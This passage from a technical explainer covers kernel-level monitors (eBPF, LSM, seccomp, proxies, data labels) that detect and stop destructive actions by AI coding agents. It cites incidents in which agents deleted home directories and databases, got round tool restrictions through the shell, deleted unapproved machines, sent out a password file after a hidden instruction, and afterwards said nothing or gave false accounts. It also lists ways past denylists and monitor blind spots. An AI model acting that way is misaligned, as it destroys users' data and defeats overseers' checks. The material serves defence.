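# Runtime tripwires for AI agents: detecting, stopping and undoing destructive actions as they happen

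## Why monitors watch effects instead of commands

A runtime tripwire is a monitor that watches what an AI agent does to a computer and responds automatically when the effects look destructive. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through a tool and reads the result. People use agents to write software, run servers and sort files, mostly with their own permissions, so an agent's mistake can affect anything its user can access. The most similar existing tool is endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that watches computers for malicious behaviour and can kill processes or isolate machines. EDR is designed to catch intruders, but an agent is a program that the owner started on purpose and wants to keep running, which makes damage harder to tell from work.

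On 10 July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in a Mac's home directory when an AI agent carried out a cleanup task. Shumer was using OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released the day before. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) expanded the variable `$HOME` incorrectly and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which deletes that directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Shumer killed the process before it finished, but much of the damage was already done.

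`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that a program inherits from the program that started it. It normally holds the path of the user's home directory. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, looked into "a handful of reports" of this kind. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said that the most common cause was the model trying to point `$HOME` at a temporary directory, then deleting `$HOME` itself by mistake. This can happen because an override lasts only in the shell that sets it and in the programs which that shell starts, so a deletion that runs from a fresh shell uses the original value. Sottiaux wrote that most of the cases came from sessions in full access mode, without a sandbox (a restriction on which files and connections a program can reach) and without auto review, OpenAI's automatic check for high-risk actions.

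This case is weak evidence against checking commands, because the fatal command named the home directory in full, right after `rm -rf`, and a simple filter would have caught it. It does show how slow a person is as a tripwire. Other reports from the same week are stronger evidence against filters, because the damage came from a copying tool and a test suite, which few people would think to put on a list of forbidden commands. *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (Akita, 2026) describes a test machine on which the same model ran the copying tool `rsync` against the root of the disk, with a deletion option switched on, and wiped the system directories `/var` and `/etc`. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a live database to what the model afterwards described as "destructive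 integration tests".

### From the command to the effect

A model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (Claude Code and Codex are examples), turns that text into action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harness usually works. The harness gives the model some built-in tools, such as ones for reading or editing a file, and a shell tool that runs any command line. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness may show the user an approval prompt, then runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which issues its next request. One session can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

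When an agent uses the shell tool, the harness passes its command to the shell as a string. The shell replaces variables, wildcards and abbreviations such as `~` with actual paths and starts a program. That program may take instructions from other files and start more programs. To open or delete a file, start a process or send data, the shell and these programs make system calls, which are requests that the operating system's kernel carries out or refuses. The effect is the resulting change or transfer, such as a deleted file, a new process or data that has left the machine.

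Each step between a command's text and its execution can change what the command does. In December 2025 a Claude Code session deleted most of a user's Mac with a command that Willison (2025) quoted: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the whole home directory. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a similar case from the month before, in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~`. To remove it, Claude Code ran `rm -rf ~` without quotation marks, and the shell replaced `~` with the path to the real home directory before `rm` started. Someone who knew about the junk folder could have read that command carefully and still approved it.

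In those two cases the text of the command at least contains a clue, but with `make` it may not. `make` is a program that builds software by following a recipe file, the Makefile, and `make clean` by convention removes the leftovers of earlier builds. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`. In one, the Makefile's clean step deletes only `build/`, which the next build recreates. In the other, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command has to give the same answer for both projects, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

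Zhong and colleagues tested agents on commands like this using 11 tiny projects, of 10 to 41 lines each, in which a routine request (run the linter, apply the data migration) sets off damage that the user did not ask for. Depending on the project, the damaging code was in a readable script, behind a Makefile that calls a second script, behind a longer chain, or inside a compiled program without its source. Claude Code did the damage in ten of the eleven projects, and in the other it decompiled the program and checked with the user first. GitHub's Copilot also did the damage in ten. Gemini did it in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex hit the limits of its sandbox and then asked the user to let the command run outside it, with a prompt that showed the command but not the damage. These were models from early 2026, and later ones may well inspect commands before running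 them. But the projects were small to make inspection easy, and a real build can involve thousands of files.

### What 290 public reports show

The same paper contains the largest study so far of how agents damage files. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026: 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 forum threads, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated method of attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labeled the impact and cause of 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and compared its labels with their own on the first 100. They also reviewed the agent's output by hand while they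 refined the definitions.

The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the answer was unknown. Bad writes made up 44%, typically source files that the agent overwrote with stubs or cut to zero length. Deletions made up 39% and leaked secrets 17%, so a monitor that counts only deletions misses the largest group. In 42% of reports, the harm reached outside the project folder. Permanent loss occurred in 40% of cases (23% total, 17% partial). Another 29% took real effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix, for instance with one command in the version-control system Git.

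Agents often don't raise the alarm themselves. Where the report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account of events in another 11%.

Zhong and colleagues assessed causes across all 290 reports. Of these, 52 (18%) involved what they call an effect-blind filter, a check on the command string that attackers or agents could bypass or that allowed something harmful. In another group of 77, which may overlap with the first, the harness guarded its built-in tools but the agent reached the same files through the shell, using `cat` to read files that the file-reading tool had refused to open.

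These reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble over those two years. A case also enters the sample only if somebody noticed the harm and cared enough to post about it. This probably inflates the share of unrecoverable losses, since people have little reason to report a file they restored with one command, and it lowers the share of credential leaks, which may never be noticed. The study's finding that 83% of users noticed the harm immediately likewise leaves out users who never noticed and so never filed an issue. The counts per product (97 reports for Claude Code, 28 for Copilot) don't rank the products by safety, because they depend on how many people use each one and where they complain. OpenAI is in a better position to count, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026)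 quotes Sottiaux as saying that the July deletions happen "extremely rarely". The 290 reports do establish that these failures occur, across 13 different harnesses, and roughly what forms they take. That is most of what someone needs to know to design a tripwire, but not enough to decide how much to spend on one.

### Why lists of forbidden commands leak

Most harnesses sort shell commands with three lists. A denylist holds patterns that the harness always refuses, an allowlist holds patterns that run without a question, and everything else goes to the user or to a second model for approval. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, argue that the denylist carries most of the weight, because users accept 93% of approval requests. (They put that down to fatigue. The figure would look the same if 93% of the requests were harmless.)

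A denylist has to cover every way of doing what it is meant to prevent. To prevent deletion, it must cover `rm`, `unlink`, `find` with its `-delete` option, Python's `os.remove`, the deletion options of `rsync`, and anything else installed on the machine that can delete files. Chen and Lin set out to measure how incomplete real denylists are. They define an operation as a change in the state of the machine, s′ = o(s), such as "the file at this path no longer exists". A list incompletely blocks an operation if it stops at least one command that performs it but lets at least one other through. This definition is fair to the list's writer because it excludes operations they never tried to block.

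Researchers tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. A language model read the documentation of each command on a standard Debian Linux system and proposed ways the command might perform one of seven file operations. A sandbox then ran every proposal on marker files. For deletion, the test was whether an existing file was gone afterwards. Of the lists that tried to block an operation, between 69.0% and 98.6%, depending on the operation, missed at least one command that could perform it. To close these gaps, a list needed an average of 54 more commands for deletion and 217 more for reading files.

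Few of the missing commands were obscure. Commands whose short help page mentions an operation were bypasses far more often than commands whose page does not (40.1% against 5.7%). Some gaps are probably deliberate, because a command with several uses is awkward to ban. Anthropic's own engineers also left a gap in Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a built-in list to send code-running commands to a second model for review. The list named Python, Bash and a dozen or so others but omitted AWK, a text-processing tool that is on every Unix system and can start Bash.

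These percentages measure whether a way around the list exists, and Chen and Lin assume an adversary who knows the list and dictates the agent's commands. An agent that does damage by mistake will often use `rm`, and a list that includes `rm` will stop that command. This protection is probably weaker than it seems, though, because agents try another way when something fails.

The 77 reports of agents slipping past a tool policy through the shell are mostly of that kind, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the model as prone to circumventing restrictions that get in the way of its task. A persistent agent can find the gap in a list without any malice. Chen and Lin's counts are also a lower bound, since their model can only have found some of the bypasses and they left out network operations.

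### What command checks do better

Command checks are still worth having. Matching a string against a few hundred patterns takes almost no compute, and because the check happens before the command runs, any destructive command it catches does no damage.

A human or model reviewer who sees the conversation as well as the command can also compare the action with what the user wanted, which is impossible from effects alone. In one internal session described in OpenAI's system card, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, picked three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on those, possibly losing uncommitted work. Deleting the wrong machine looks the same as deleting the right one at the level of system calls, so a reviewer needs the user's instruction to detect the error.

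Effect monitoring also has a blind spot for actions carried out on other machines. If the agent asks a remote service to drop a database, a monitor on the user's laptop detects little more than an outgoing connection.

### From sensor to response

Monitors watch effects because many different commands can delete a file, and any new script adds another, but ordinary programs delete files through only a few system calls. `rm`, `find -delete` and `os.remove` all use these calls, so a monitor that watches them can detect a deletion regardless of which program made the call.

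A monitor that watches effects gets its information from hooks, which are points in the kernel where it can observe an operation and, at some of them, refuse it. On Linux, monitors usually use eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the kernel at those hooks. Each event identifies a process, an operation and a target, for example "process 4121 deletes this path". The monitor then has to determine whether the process belongs to the agent, since the user's own editor deletes files too. It can trace which process started which. It can also label processes and files to record what has influenced them. These labels spread as data moves, so a process that reads a private key gets a label, and so does any file it writes afterwards.

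The monitor checks the events against a trip condition, which is the rule, count or judgement that sets off the tripwire. "Any write to the folder of login keys" is a rule. "More than 200 deletions in ten seconds outside the build folder" is a count. A judgement might come from a second model that reads a summary of the changes. Each of them will sometimes produce a false positive, which is a legitimate action that the tripwire flags or stops. For example, developers routinely clear out a project's downloaded packages, which can delete tens of thousands of files.

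Once the condition is met, a tripwire has four possible responses:

- **Warn.** The monitor notifies the user or the agent and lets the operation proceed. A false positive costs only attention, but so much goes by unread that a warning protects little when nobody is at the keyboard.
- **Deny.** The kernel refuses the single operation and the program gets an error. Nothing is lost, but the agent keeps running and may try another route.
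- **Stop.** The monitor halts the agent and the processes it has started. Whatever they did before the halt stays done.
- **Restore.** The monitor returns the files to an earlier state, which works only if something saved that state beforehand.

Stopping a destructive command saves more when detection latency, the time from the first destructive operation until the monitor recognises it, is short. The loss is roughly the deletion speed multiplied by the sum of this latency and the time the halt takes. If a command deletes 5,000 files a second, detection takes 0.3 seconds and the halt takes another 0.1, 2,000 files are lost. That is far better than losing a whole home directory, but the lost files could still include important work, such as a thesis.

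That remainder is why a stop is paired with a restore. The saved state can be a snapshot, which is a copy of the files at one moment. Copy-on-write reduces the work of making one by copying data only when something is about to change it. The system can instead use staging, which keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files until someone accepts them, as Zhong and colleagues' filesystem YoloFS does. *Shall We Approve?* similarly runs each command in a snapshotted container before deciding whether to approve it. Accepting the changes, or releasing a held external action, is called a commit, and discarding or reversing them is called a rollback. A rollback can restore a deleted folder but can't retrieve a password that has already left the machine, so for transfers the tripwire has to deny the operation before it happens.

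## Placing sensors on files, processes and the network

A tripwire can deny an operation only if one of its sensors checks the operation before the kernel carries it out. Many sensors only report operations, sometimes after a file has been deleted. Linux has half a dozen places to put a sensor. To see how they differ, suppose an agent runs `sh tidy.sh`, a script with two lines. The first, `rm -rf old-reports`, deletes a folder of three files, and the second uses `curl` to post a message to a web address.

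On a typical Linux system, the shell starts `rm` as a new process. `rm` opens the folder and gets a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open folder in later calls. It lists the contents, then makes one `unlinkat` system call for each of the three files and a fourth to remove the empty folder. Then the shell starts `curl`, which looks up the server's address, makes a `connect` call and sends encrypted data.

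### Tracepoints and probes

A tracepoint is a fixed marker that kernel developers placed in the code, such as at the start and end of system calls. A kprobe can hook almost any kernel function, and fentry is a newer, faster way to hook a function's entry. When the kernel reaches one of these points, it runs the eBPF program that the monitor attached there. Attaching a program requires root or similar privileges.

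For `tidy.sh`, a tracepoint on `unlinkat` records four events, each with a process number and the call's raw arguments. `rm` refers to the folder by its descriptor, so the first event identifies the file only as "descriptor 4, `a.csv`". The `connect` event holds only a pointer to the address in memory. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a monitor for malicious machine-learning models that solves both problems. Its eBPF programs copy the address and port out of memory. When a process opens a file, they also add the file's descriptor and path to a map for that process.

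Tracepoints and kprobes can report an operation but can't block it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes BPFence, a tool that compiles security policies into eBPF programs. Its compiler rejects any policy that would deny an event the program can only observe. Other tools would benefit from the same check, because a "deny" rule on a tracepoint doesn't stop the operation.

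An entry hook also records attempts that the kernel then rejects. To count only successful deletions, the monitor needs a second hook on the exit, where it can read the return code. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much CPU time such hooks add on a 24-core server. With entry hooks alone, recording file creation while a benchmark wrote 50,000 files added 8.1% with fentry, 8.6% with tracepoints and 9.1% with kprobes. Recording 50,000 process starts or web connections added less than 2% with any of them. The overhead therefore depends far more on what the agent is doing than on which of these three hooks the monitor uses.

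### Hooks that can refuse

The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework is a set of checkpoints that the kernel passes before sensitive operations. SELinux, a long-established access control system, uses them, and eBPF programs have been able to attach to them since Linux 5.7. If the program returns an error code, the kernel refuses the operation. For `tidy.sh`, an LSM program can run before `rm` deletes each of the three files and the folder, and before `curl` connects. If it denies the deletions, `rm` prints an error, but the shell still runs the second line because shell scripts don't stop by default when a command fails. The tripwire therefore needs a separate rule for the connection.

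An LSM program that runs last in the chain gets both the arguments and the outcome from a single attachment, because the kernel reaches it only if every other module has allowed the operation. In Houssel and colleagues' file test, this approach added 7.3% overhead. Fentry and kprobe programs on the same kernel functions added 10.0% and 13.0% when they also recorded the outcome.

Galletta timed single operations on a laptop. Opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without a monitor, and a one-rule policy added 240 nanoseconds. Working out the file's full path took about 70% of that added time. The hook added only 61 nanoseconds for processes that the policy didn't target. In a more realistic test, throughput on the nginx web server fell by 5.5%. This overhead is low enough to leave the sensor on all day. A more common obstacle is that some Linux distributions ship with eBPF's LSM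 support switched off, and turning it on requires root access and a boot option.

### Holding a call for an outside decision

An eBPF program has to be small and quick, so it can't call a language model to judge whether a deletion makes sense. Two older facilities let an ordinary program make that decision. The first is `ptrace`, the interface that debuggers use, which can stop a program at every system call and let the tracer inspect or change it. Users can trace their own processes without root. But constantly switching between the two programs is slow, and each process can have only one tracer, so a malicious program can block monitoring of a process by becoming its tracer first.

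The second is seccomp, a kernel filter for system calls, in its notification mode. The filter selects certain calls, and the kernel suspends the calling thread until a supervisor process replies. The supervisor can let the call through or make it fail with an error it specifies. This doesn't need root either, if the agent's processes first give up the ability to gain new privileges.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses this mode to have a language model judge a coding agent's system calls. A fixed list and a cache handle nearly all the decisions. In an average task without an attack, the model judged 7.8 of 28,167 decisions, at about 3.3 seconds each. Even so, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60. The success rate of 340 planted attacks fell from 99.4% to 10.6%.

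They also tested AgentSentinel, an earlier monitor that judges events after they occur and kills the process responsible. It let 33.8% of the attacks succeed. In 24 cases it killed the process only after the damage was complete, and in another 37 it prevented only part of the damage. One of the 24 was the deletion of `/etc/gshadow`, which holds group passwords. Removing that file takes a single system call, so a monitor that waits for a report of the event can't save it. A recursive deletion of a home directory takes longer, so killing the process would save more than it did in these tests.

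Refusing a single operation also does less harm when the monitor is wrong. In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer wrongly denied an operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result. A typical case was `ls` trying to open `/etc/passwd` to look up user names. When the kernel blocks this, `ls` prints the numeric IDs instead.

The Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* page describes notification as "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy". This is because the kernel rereads the call's arguments from the program's memory after the supervisor approves it, and another thread may have changed them by then. A supervisor can avoid this by performing the operation itself, for instance by opening the file and passing the descriptor to the program. Any tripwire that holds calls for approval must address this problem, at least if it has to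 withstand an agent under an attacker's control.

### File notification and filesystem layers

Virus scanners on Linux often use fanotify, which can watch a whole mounted filesystem. According to the Linux manual's *fanotify(7)* page, it produces notification events, which only report activity, and permission events, which hold an access until the listener allows or denies it. Permission events require administrator privileges and cover opening or reading a file or folder and opening a file to execute it. Deletions and renames produce only notifications. A listener could therefore stop `tidy.sh` by refusing to let `rm` start or open the folder, but once `rm` has the folder open, fanotify can only report the deletions. It does not record the network connection.

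Fanotify can also undercount deletions. The kernel may merge consecutive events from the same process about the same object. Events identify the deleted file only if the listener enabled that option when it set up the watch. If they identify only the parent folder, the kernel could merge several deletions into one event, and a tripwire set to "200 deletions in ten seconds" could fail to fire.

A filesystem layer sits between programs and the stored files. On Linux the usual way to build one is FUSE, which passes file operations to an ordinary program. The agent works in a folder that this program provides, so the program receives every write, rename and deletion inside it and can refuse the operation or redirect it into staging. The program also receives the content of each write, so it can detect that an agent is replacing a source file with a stub. Users can usually mount such a layer without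 root. Each request that the kernel can't answer from its cache requires a round trip to another process, which slows down builds with thousands of small files. The layer's main weakness is that it records nothing outside its own folder, and much of the damage that Zhong and colleagues catalogued was outside the project.

### Reading network requests

A kernel sensor records the `curl` line in `tidy.sh` as a connection to an IP address on port 443. Because the content is encrypted, the sensor can't distinguish downloading a package from uploading a private key. A network proxy, which relays the agent's traffic, can distinguish them if it decrypts the traffic. To do this, it presents its own certificate, which the agent's programs must trust. It can then read the domain, full URL and body of each web request, and refuse the request before forwarding any of it.

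AgentBouncer combines the two levels. It denies every `connect` call except those to the local machine and to its proxy, and the proxy submits each request for judgement. The extra information helped in Joos and Pradel's tests. AgentSentinel, which had no access to addresses or bodies, judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, while AgentBouncer did so in 2. For traffic that isn't HTTP, AgentBouncer's model gets only the destination host and port.

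A proxy can run without special privileges, but preventing traffic from bypassing it requires them. *Grimlock* (2026) describes one way to do this, using eBPF programs to redirect an agent's sockets to a guard proxy without changing the agent's code. The delay a proxy adds matters to a busy web service but is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each model response. In a test of a web application at 1,500 requests a second, *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026) found that the widely used proxy Envoy spent 1.8 milliseconds per request parsing the protocol, 54% of its total overhead. A specialised version inside the kernel reduced the total to 0.12 milliseconds.

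The sensors record the following for `tidy.sh`:

| Sensor | Deletion | Connection | Can it refuse? | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint, kprobe or fentry | Four removals and their return codes | Address and port | No | Root |
| LSM hook | Four removals, each before it happens | Address and port, before connecting | Yes | Root and kernel support |
| Seccomp notification | Four held calls | One held `connect` call | Yes | None, if set up when the agent starts |
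| Fanotify | Folder opened, then removals | Nothing | Only opening, reading and executing | Root for permission events |
| Filesystem layer | Four removals, if the folder is inside it | Nothing | Yes | Usually none |
| Decrypting proxy | Nothing | Domain, full address and content | Yes | A trusted certificate, and root to prevent bypasses |

No single row is enough on its own, but LSM hooks plus a proxy are probably the best starting point for a new tripwire on Linux, because together they can block both lines of the script. If the user has no root access, a filesystem layer can reasonably replace the hooks, provided a sandbox keeps the agent inside the layer's folder.

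### macOS and Windows

Apple's equivalent of the LSM hooks is the Endpoint Security framework. Its notification events report activity, and its authorisation events let a monitor block a program from starting or a file from being opened, renamed or deleted. macOS kills the monitor if it doesn't answer each authorisation event before a deadline. The monitor must run as root, and it needs an entitlement that Apple grants to developers on request and the user's permission for full disk access. A separate framework, Network Extension, handles network filtering.

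On Windows, a minifilter driver receives file operations before the filesystem does and can make them fail. Windows programs usually delete a file by opening it and marking it for deletion, so the driver has to watch for that mark and for files opened with the "delete on close" option. Drivers can also block new processes, and the Windows Filtering Platform can block network connections. Event Tracing for Windows, the counterpart of tracepoints, reports events but can't block them. A minifilter runs in the kernel, where a bug can crash the machine, and Windows normally loads it only if it has a signature Microsoft accepts.

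### Which events belong to the agent

The simplest way to separate the agent's events from those of other programs is to track a process tree. The monitor starts with the harness's process number and adds each child process at the fork, the call that creates it. For `tidy.sh`, this links `rm` and `curl` to the shell and the shell to the harness. But Linux reuses process numbers, so a monitor that doesn't clear its records when a process exits may attribute an unrelated program's later actions to the agent. BPFence clears its records on exit and copies each process's history to its children.

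A control group (cgroup), a kernel-managed group that child processes join automatically, is more reliable. Each container gets its own. If the harness starts the agent in a fresh cgroup, the agent's processes stay in it even when their parents exit. Since Linux 6.0, an LSM program can attach to one cgroup and run only for its members. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and traced one of them. In the process test, monitoring used 0.45% of CPU time when the program was attached to the cgroup, 0.85% when it ran for every process and checked each one's cgroup, and 1.66% when the monitor recorded everything and filtered afterwards.

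BPFence loads its programs, fills in the list of target processes and only then attaches the hooks. If it attached the hooks before filling in the list, a rule that kills offenders would briefly apply to every process on the computer.

### Labels that follow the data

Process trees and cgroups can't account for what happens when another program uses a file that the agent wrote. For this a monitor needs labels. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, give each process and each regular file a mark that is either on or off, where "on" means that the agent may have influenced it. The agent's own process starts out marked, and four rules spread the mark:

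1. **Process to child.** A new process inherits its parent's mark and keeps it when it loads a different program.
2. **Process to file.** When a marked process successfully writes to a file, the file becomes marked. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark, because the mark belongs to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, and not to the name.
3. **File to process.** When an unmarked process successfully reads from a marked file, the process becomes marked.
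4. **Child to parent on exit.** When a marked child exits, its parent becomes marked.

Each item has a value τ, which is 1 if the item is marked and 0 if it is not. An event with source *i* and destination *j* sets τⱼ to τⱼ ∨ τᵢ, where ∨ means "or", so in this model a mark can spread but never clear.

In the main test, the agent (process 1001) starts a script (process 1002), which inherits the mark by rule 1. The script writes `intermediate_config.tmp`, and rule 2 marks the file. The script then starts `mv` (process 1003), which renames the file to `target_cpuinfo`, and the file keeps its mark. A monitoring script unrelated to the agent (process 1005), already running on the machine, starts `cat` (process 1004) to read the renamed file. Rule 3 marks `cat`, and when `cat` exits, rule 4 marks the monitoring script. A later write to `monitor.log` then traces back to the agent, although no process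 in the agent's tree touched that log. Langfuse, which records an agent's activity from inside the application, could not trace the activity past the file.

Agent-Warden reconstructed this chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines, with both of its methods for storing marks. This shows that the code follows the rules, but not how often the rules mark something the agent didn't really influence, which could be often. A backup program that reads one marked file becomes marked, and so does everything it writes from then on. Rule 4 spreads a mark even if the parent never used the child's output. A tripwire that denied operations just because a process was marked would soon block the user's own software, so it is safer to use a mark as one part of a trip condition.

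Cui and colleagues measured Agent-Warden's end-to-end overhead at 0.2–3.5%. Their synthetic workload ran 1,000 cycles of starting a process, running a command, reading and writing a file and renaming it, over 90 rounds. On a 16-core AMD desktop processor, the overhead was 0.2% with marks in a shared table and 1.1% with marks attached to the kernel's own process and file records. Both figures are smaller than their standard deviations. On an 8-core ARM processor, the overhead was 3.5% with either method. It would probably be lower for a real agent, which spends much of its time waiting for the model. These figures cover only observation, because Agent-Warden doesn't block any actions.

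### Joining the model's words to kernel events

A label shows that the agent influenced an event but not what the agent was trying to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of that intent from the model's traffic. It attaches probes to the encryption-library functions that send and receive data, where the text is still readable, and so captures prompts and responses without a proxy. Other eBPF programs record process starts, opened files and network connections.

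AgentSight joins the two streams by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and whether a file name, address or command in the response reappears in the event. For `tidy.sh`, the response contains the text `sh tidy.sh`, which matches the event that records the shell starting. The name `old-reports` may not appear in the response, but `rm` descends from that shell, so AgentSight still links the deletions to the right response. A second language model then assesses the combined trace.

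AgentSight slowed Claude Code's work on a repository by 3.4% for reading, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. Each figure comes from three runs, which is few when the model's response times vary. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown again on similar tasks with five runs each and got 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%.

AgentSight has three published case studies. In the first, a project's README sent the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent read `/etc/passwd` and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In another, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the second model identified the loop. The last followed six coding agents that delayed each other by locking files. These cases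 show that a model can use the joined trace to explain what went wrong, but they don't include a false-alarm rate. Because the analysis runs separately from the agent, the agent had already sent the password file by the time the second model flagged the problem.

### Blind spots

An agent can get another program to act for it. Bao and colleagues had an agent install an hourly job in cron, the standard Linux scheduler. When cron ran the job, the agent's session was long over and the new process was outside its process tree, so AgentSight could not link the two. Bao and colleagues' system, AgentLoupe, gives each prompt a numbered label and attaches it to the files and sockets that the agent touches. The label passed from the job's script to the process that cron started, so AgentLoupe could trace the resulting connection back to the original prompt. AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5%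 to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues tested it on two such cases and haven't measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

Docker causes a similar problem on developers' machines. When an agent runs `docker run`, it sends a request to a background service, which starts the container outside the agent's process tree and cgroup. Agent-Warden's marks don't cross the socket that carries the request. It is easier to deny the agent access to cron's files and Docker's socket, or to require approval for that access, than to trace everything these services do afterwards.

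When the agent works on a remote machine, a local sensor can sometimes record more than the outgoing connection. For example, a process-start event for `ssh server rm -rf data` contains the remote command. In an interactive session, the later commands travel encrypted, and only a sensor on the server can record the deletions.

Monitors also lose events, because kernel sensors usually pass them through a buffer of limited size, which is most likely to overflow during a burst of activity such as a mass deletion. Houssel and colleagues tested five systems that record system activity for security investigations. Four lost 90% to 100% of the expected entries in most workloads, while the fifth, eAudit, lost none. eAudit writes a plain stream of events through a separate buffer for each processor core and leaves the analysis for later. A tripwire can depend less on the buffer by counting and denying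 deletions inside the eBPF program. It should also treat an overflow as a warning, and fanotify reports overflows with a special event.

Some operations bypass system-call sensors. Linux's `io_uring` interface lets a program queue file operations in shared memory without making a separate system call for each. Agent-Warden can't observe these queued operations, or changes a program makes to a file through mapped memory. Its marks also disappear when the machine restarts or the kernel drops a file's record from memory to free space.

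Finally, the path a sensor checks may not be the path the kernel uses. A program can pass a harmless file name, wait for the sensor to read it, and then have another thread overwrite it before the kernel reads it. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 allow this kind of swap because they take a pointer into the program's memory. Of those, 96 take a file name or similar reference this way. LSM hooks resist the attack because they run after the kernel has made its own copy.

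An agent that is merely careless won't race the monitor like this, but it will often encounter files with more than one name. If `build/cache` is a symbolic link to the user's photo folder, a rule that allows deleting any path under `build/` may also let the agent delete the photos. BPFence handles this by translating the literal paths in a policy into file identities and updating them as programs create links or rename files.

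## Writing rules for single actions, their order and the flow of data

"Do not destroy my data" is too vague for a kernel to check, because a system call does not show which data matter. Someone has to turn it into rules that specify an operation, a target, the processes covered and a response. The simplest rules protect a file path. Harder rules depend on the order of events, such as a rule that forbids a commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The hardest depend on the flow of data, such as a rule that forbids network use after reading a secret.

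### Protecting a path

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule language for agents and an eBPF engine that enforces it. One example rule, `no-delete-data`, comes from a Cloudflare project in which a local folder is a live view of a cloud storage bucket, so deleting a file there also deletes it from the cloud. The core of the rule is `block unlink "/data/moltbot/**" if AGENT`. `unlink` means deletion, and `**` matches everything under `/data/moltbot/`. An earlier line gives the label `AGENT` to any process running the program `claude`, and child processes inherit the label.

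`block` makes the kernel refuse the deletion, whereas `kill` ends the process just after the operation and `notify` only sends a message. `block` depends on eBPF's LSM support, so ActPlane's loader has a function that checks for it. The rule also includes a reason, "Never delete R2 data; the mount IS the bucket" (R2 is Cloudflare's storage service). The harness can pass this reason to the model, which would otherwise get only a permission error.

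The rule prevents deletion, but an agent can still empty or overwrite a file. Bad writes were the largest group in Zhong and colleagues' collection of incidents. Another line could block writes, but then the agent couldn't save anything in the folder. ActPlane's published grammar has no operation for renaming, so an agent could also destroy a file by moving another one over it. Path rules help least where the agent has to edit files, because a good edit and one that replaces the file with a stub can produce the same system calls.

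### Requiring an order of events

The rule `tests-before-commit`, from a Go project, depends on earlier events. It starts with `kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT`, which on its own would end every attempt by the agent to commit. The rule then adds the exception `unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0 since write "**/*.go"`. A program exits with code 0 when it succeeds, so the agent can commit only if the tests have passed since the last change to a Go file.

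The rule allows a commit only if the last successful test run came after the last write to a Go file. A monitor can enforce this with a single bit, which a successful test run sets and a write to a Go file clears. Suppose the agent edits `server.go`, which clears the bit, and then runs the tests, which fail. If it then tries to commit, ActPlane kills `git` and returns an instruction to run the tests. Once the agent has fixed the code and the tests pass, it can commit.

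Passing tests are weak evidence of good code, though. Running `go test` on one small package satisfies the rule, and so does a run after the agent has deleted the failing test. Changes to configuration files don't clear the bit, because the pattern covers only Go files. If the agent edits a file while tests run in the background, a passing result would set the bit again even though the tests may not have covered the edit. Zheng and colleagues point out that a custom Git client avoids any rule that matches the command `git`.

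Galletta's BPFence bases such rules on temporal logic, which describes what must hold over a sequence of events. The rule `forbid P when H` becomes G ¬(H ∧ P), where G means "at every event", P is the forbidden event and H becomes true once some earlier event has happened. One policy targets an intruder moving between machines. If a process has read a login key and then connected to port 22, the usual port for remote login, the kernel kills it when it tries to start another program, even though each step is common on its own. In Galletta's tests, each remembered condition added only about 19 nanoseconds to opening a file, and each extra plain rule added about 3.

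Refusing operations cannot enforce every rule about order. The rule "Verify each backup within ten minutes" is broken when the verification doesn't happen in time, so there is no operation to refuse. BPFence's compiler accepts a rule like that only if its response is an alert.

### What projects ask of their agents

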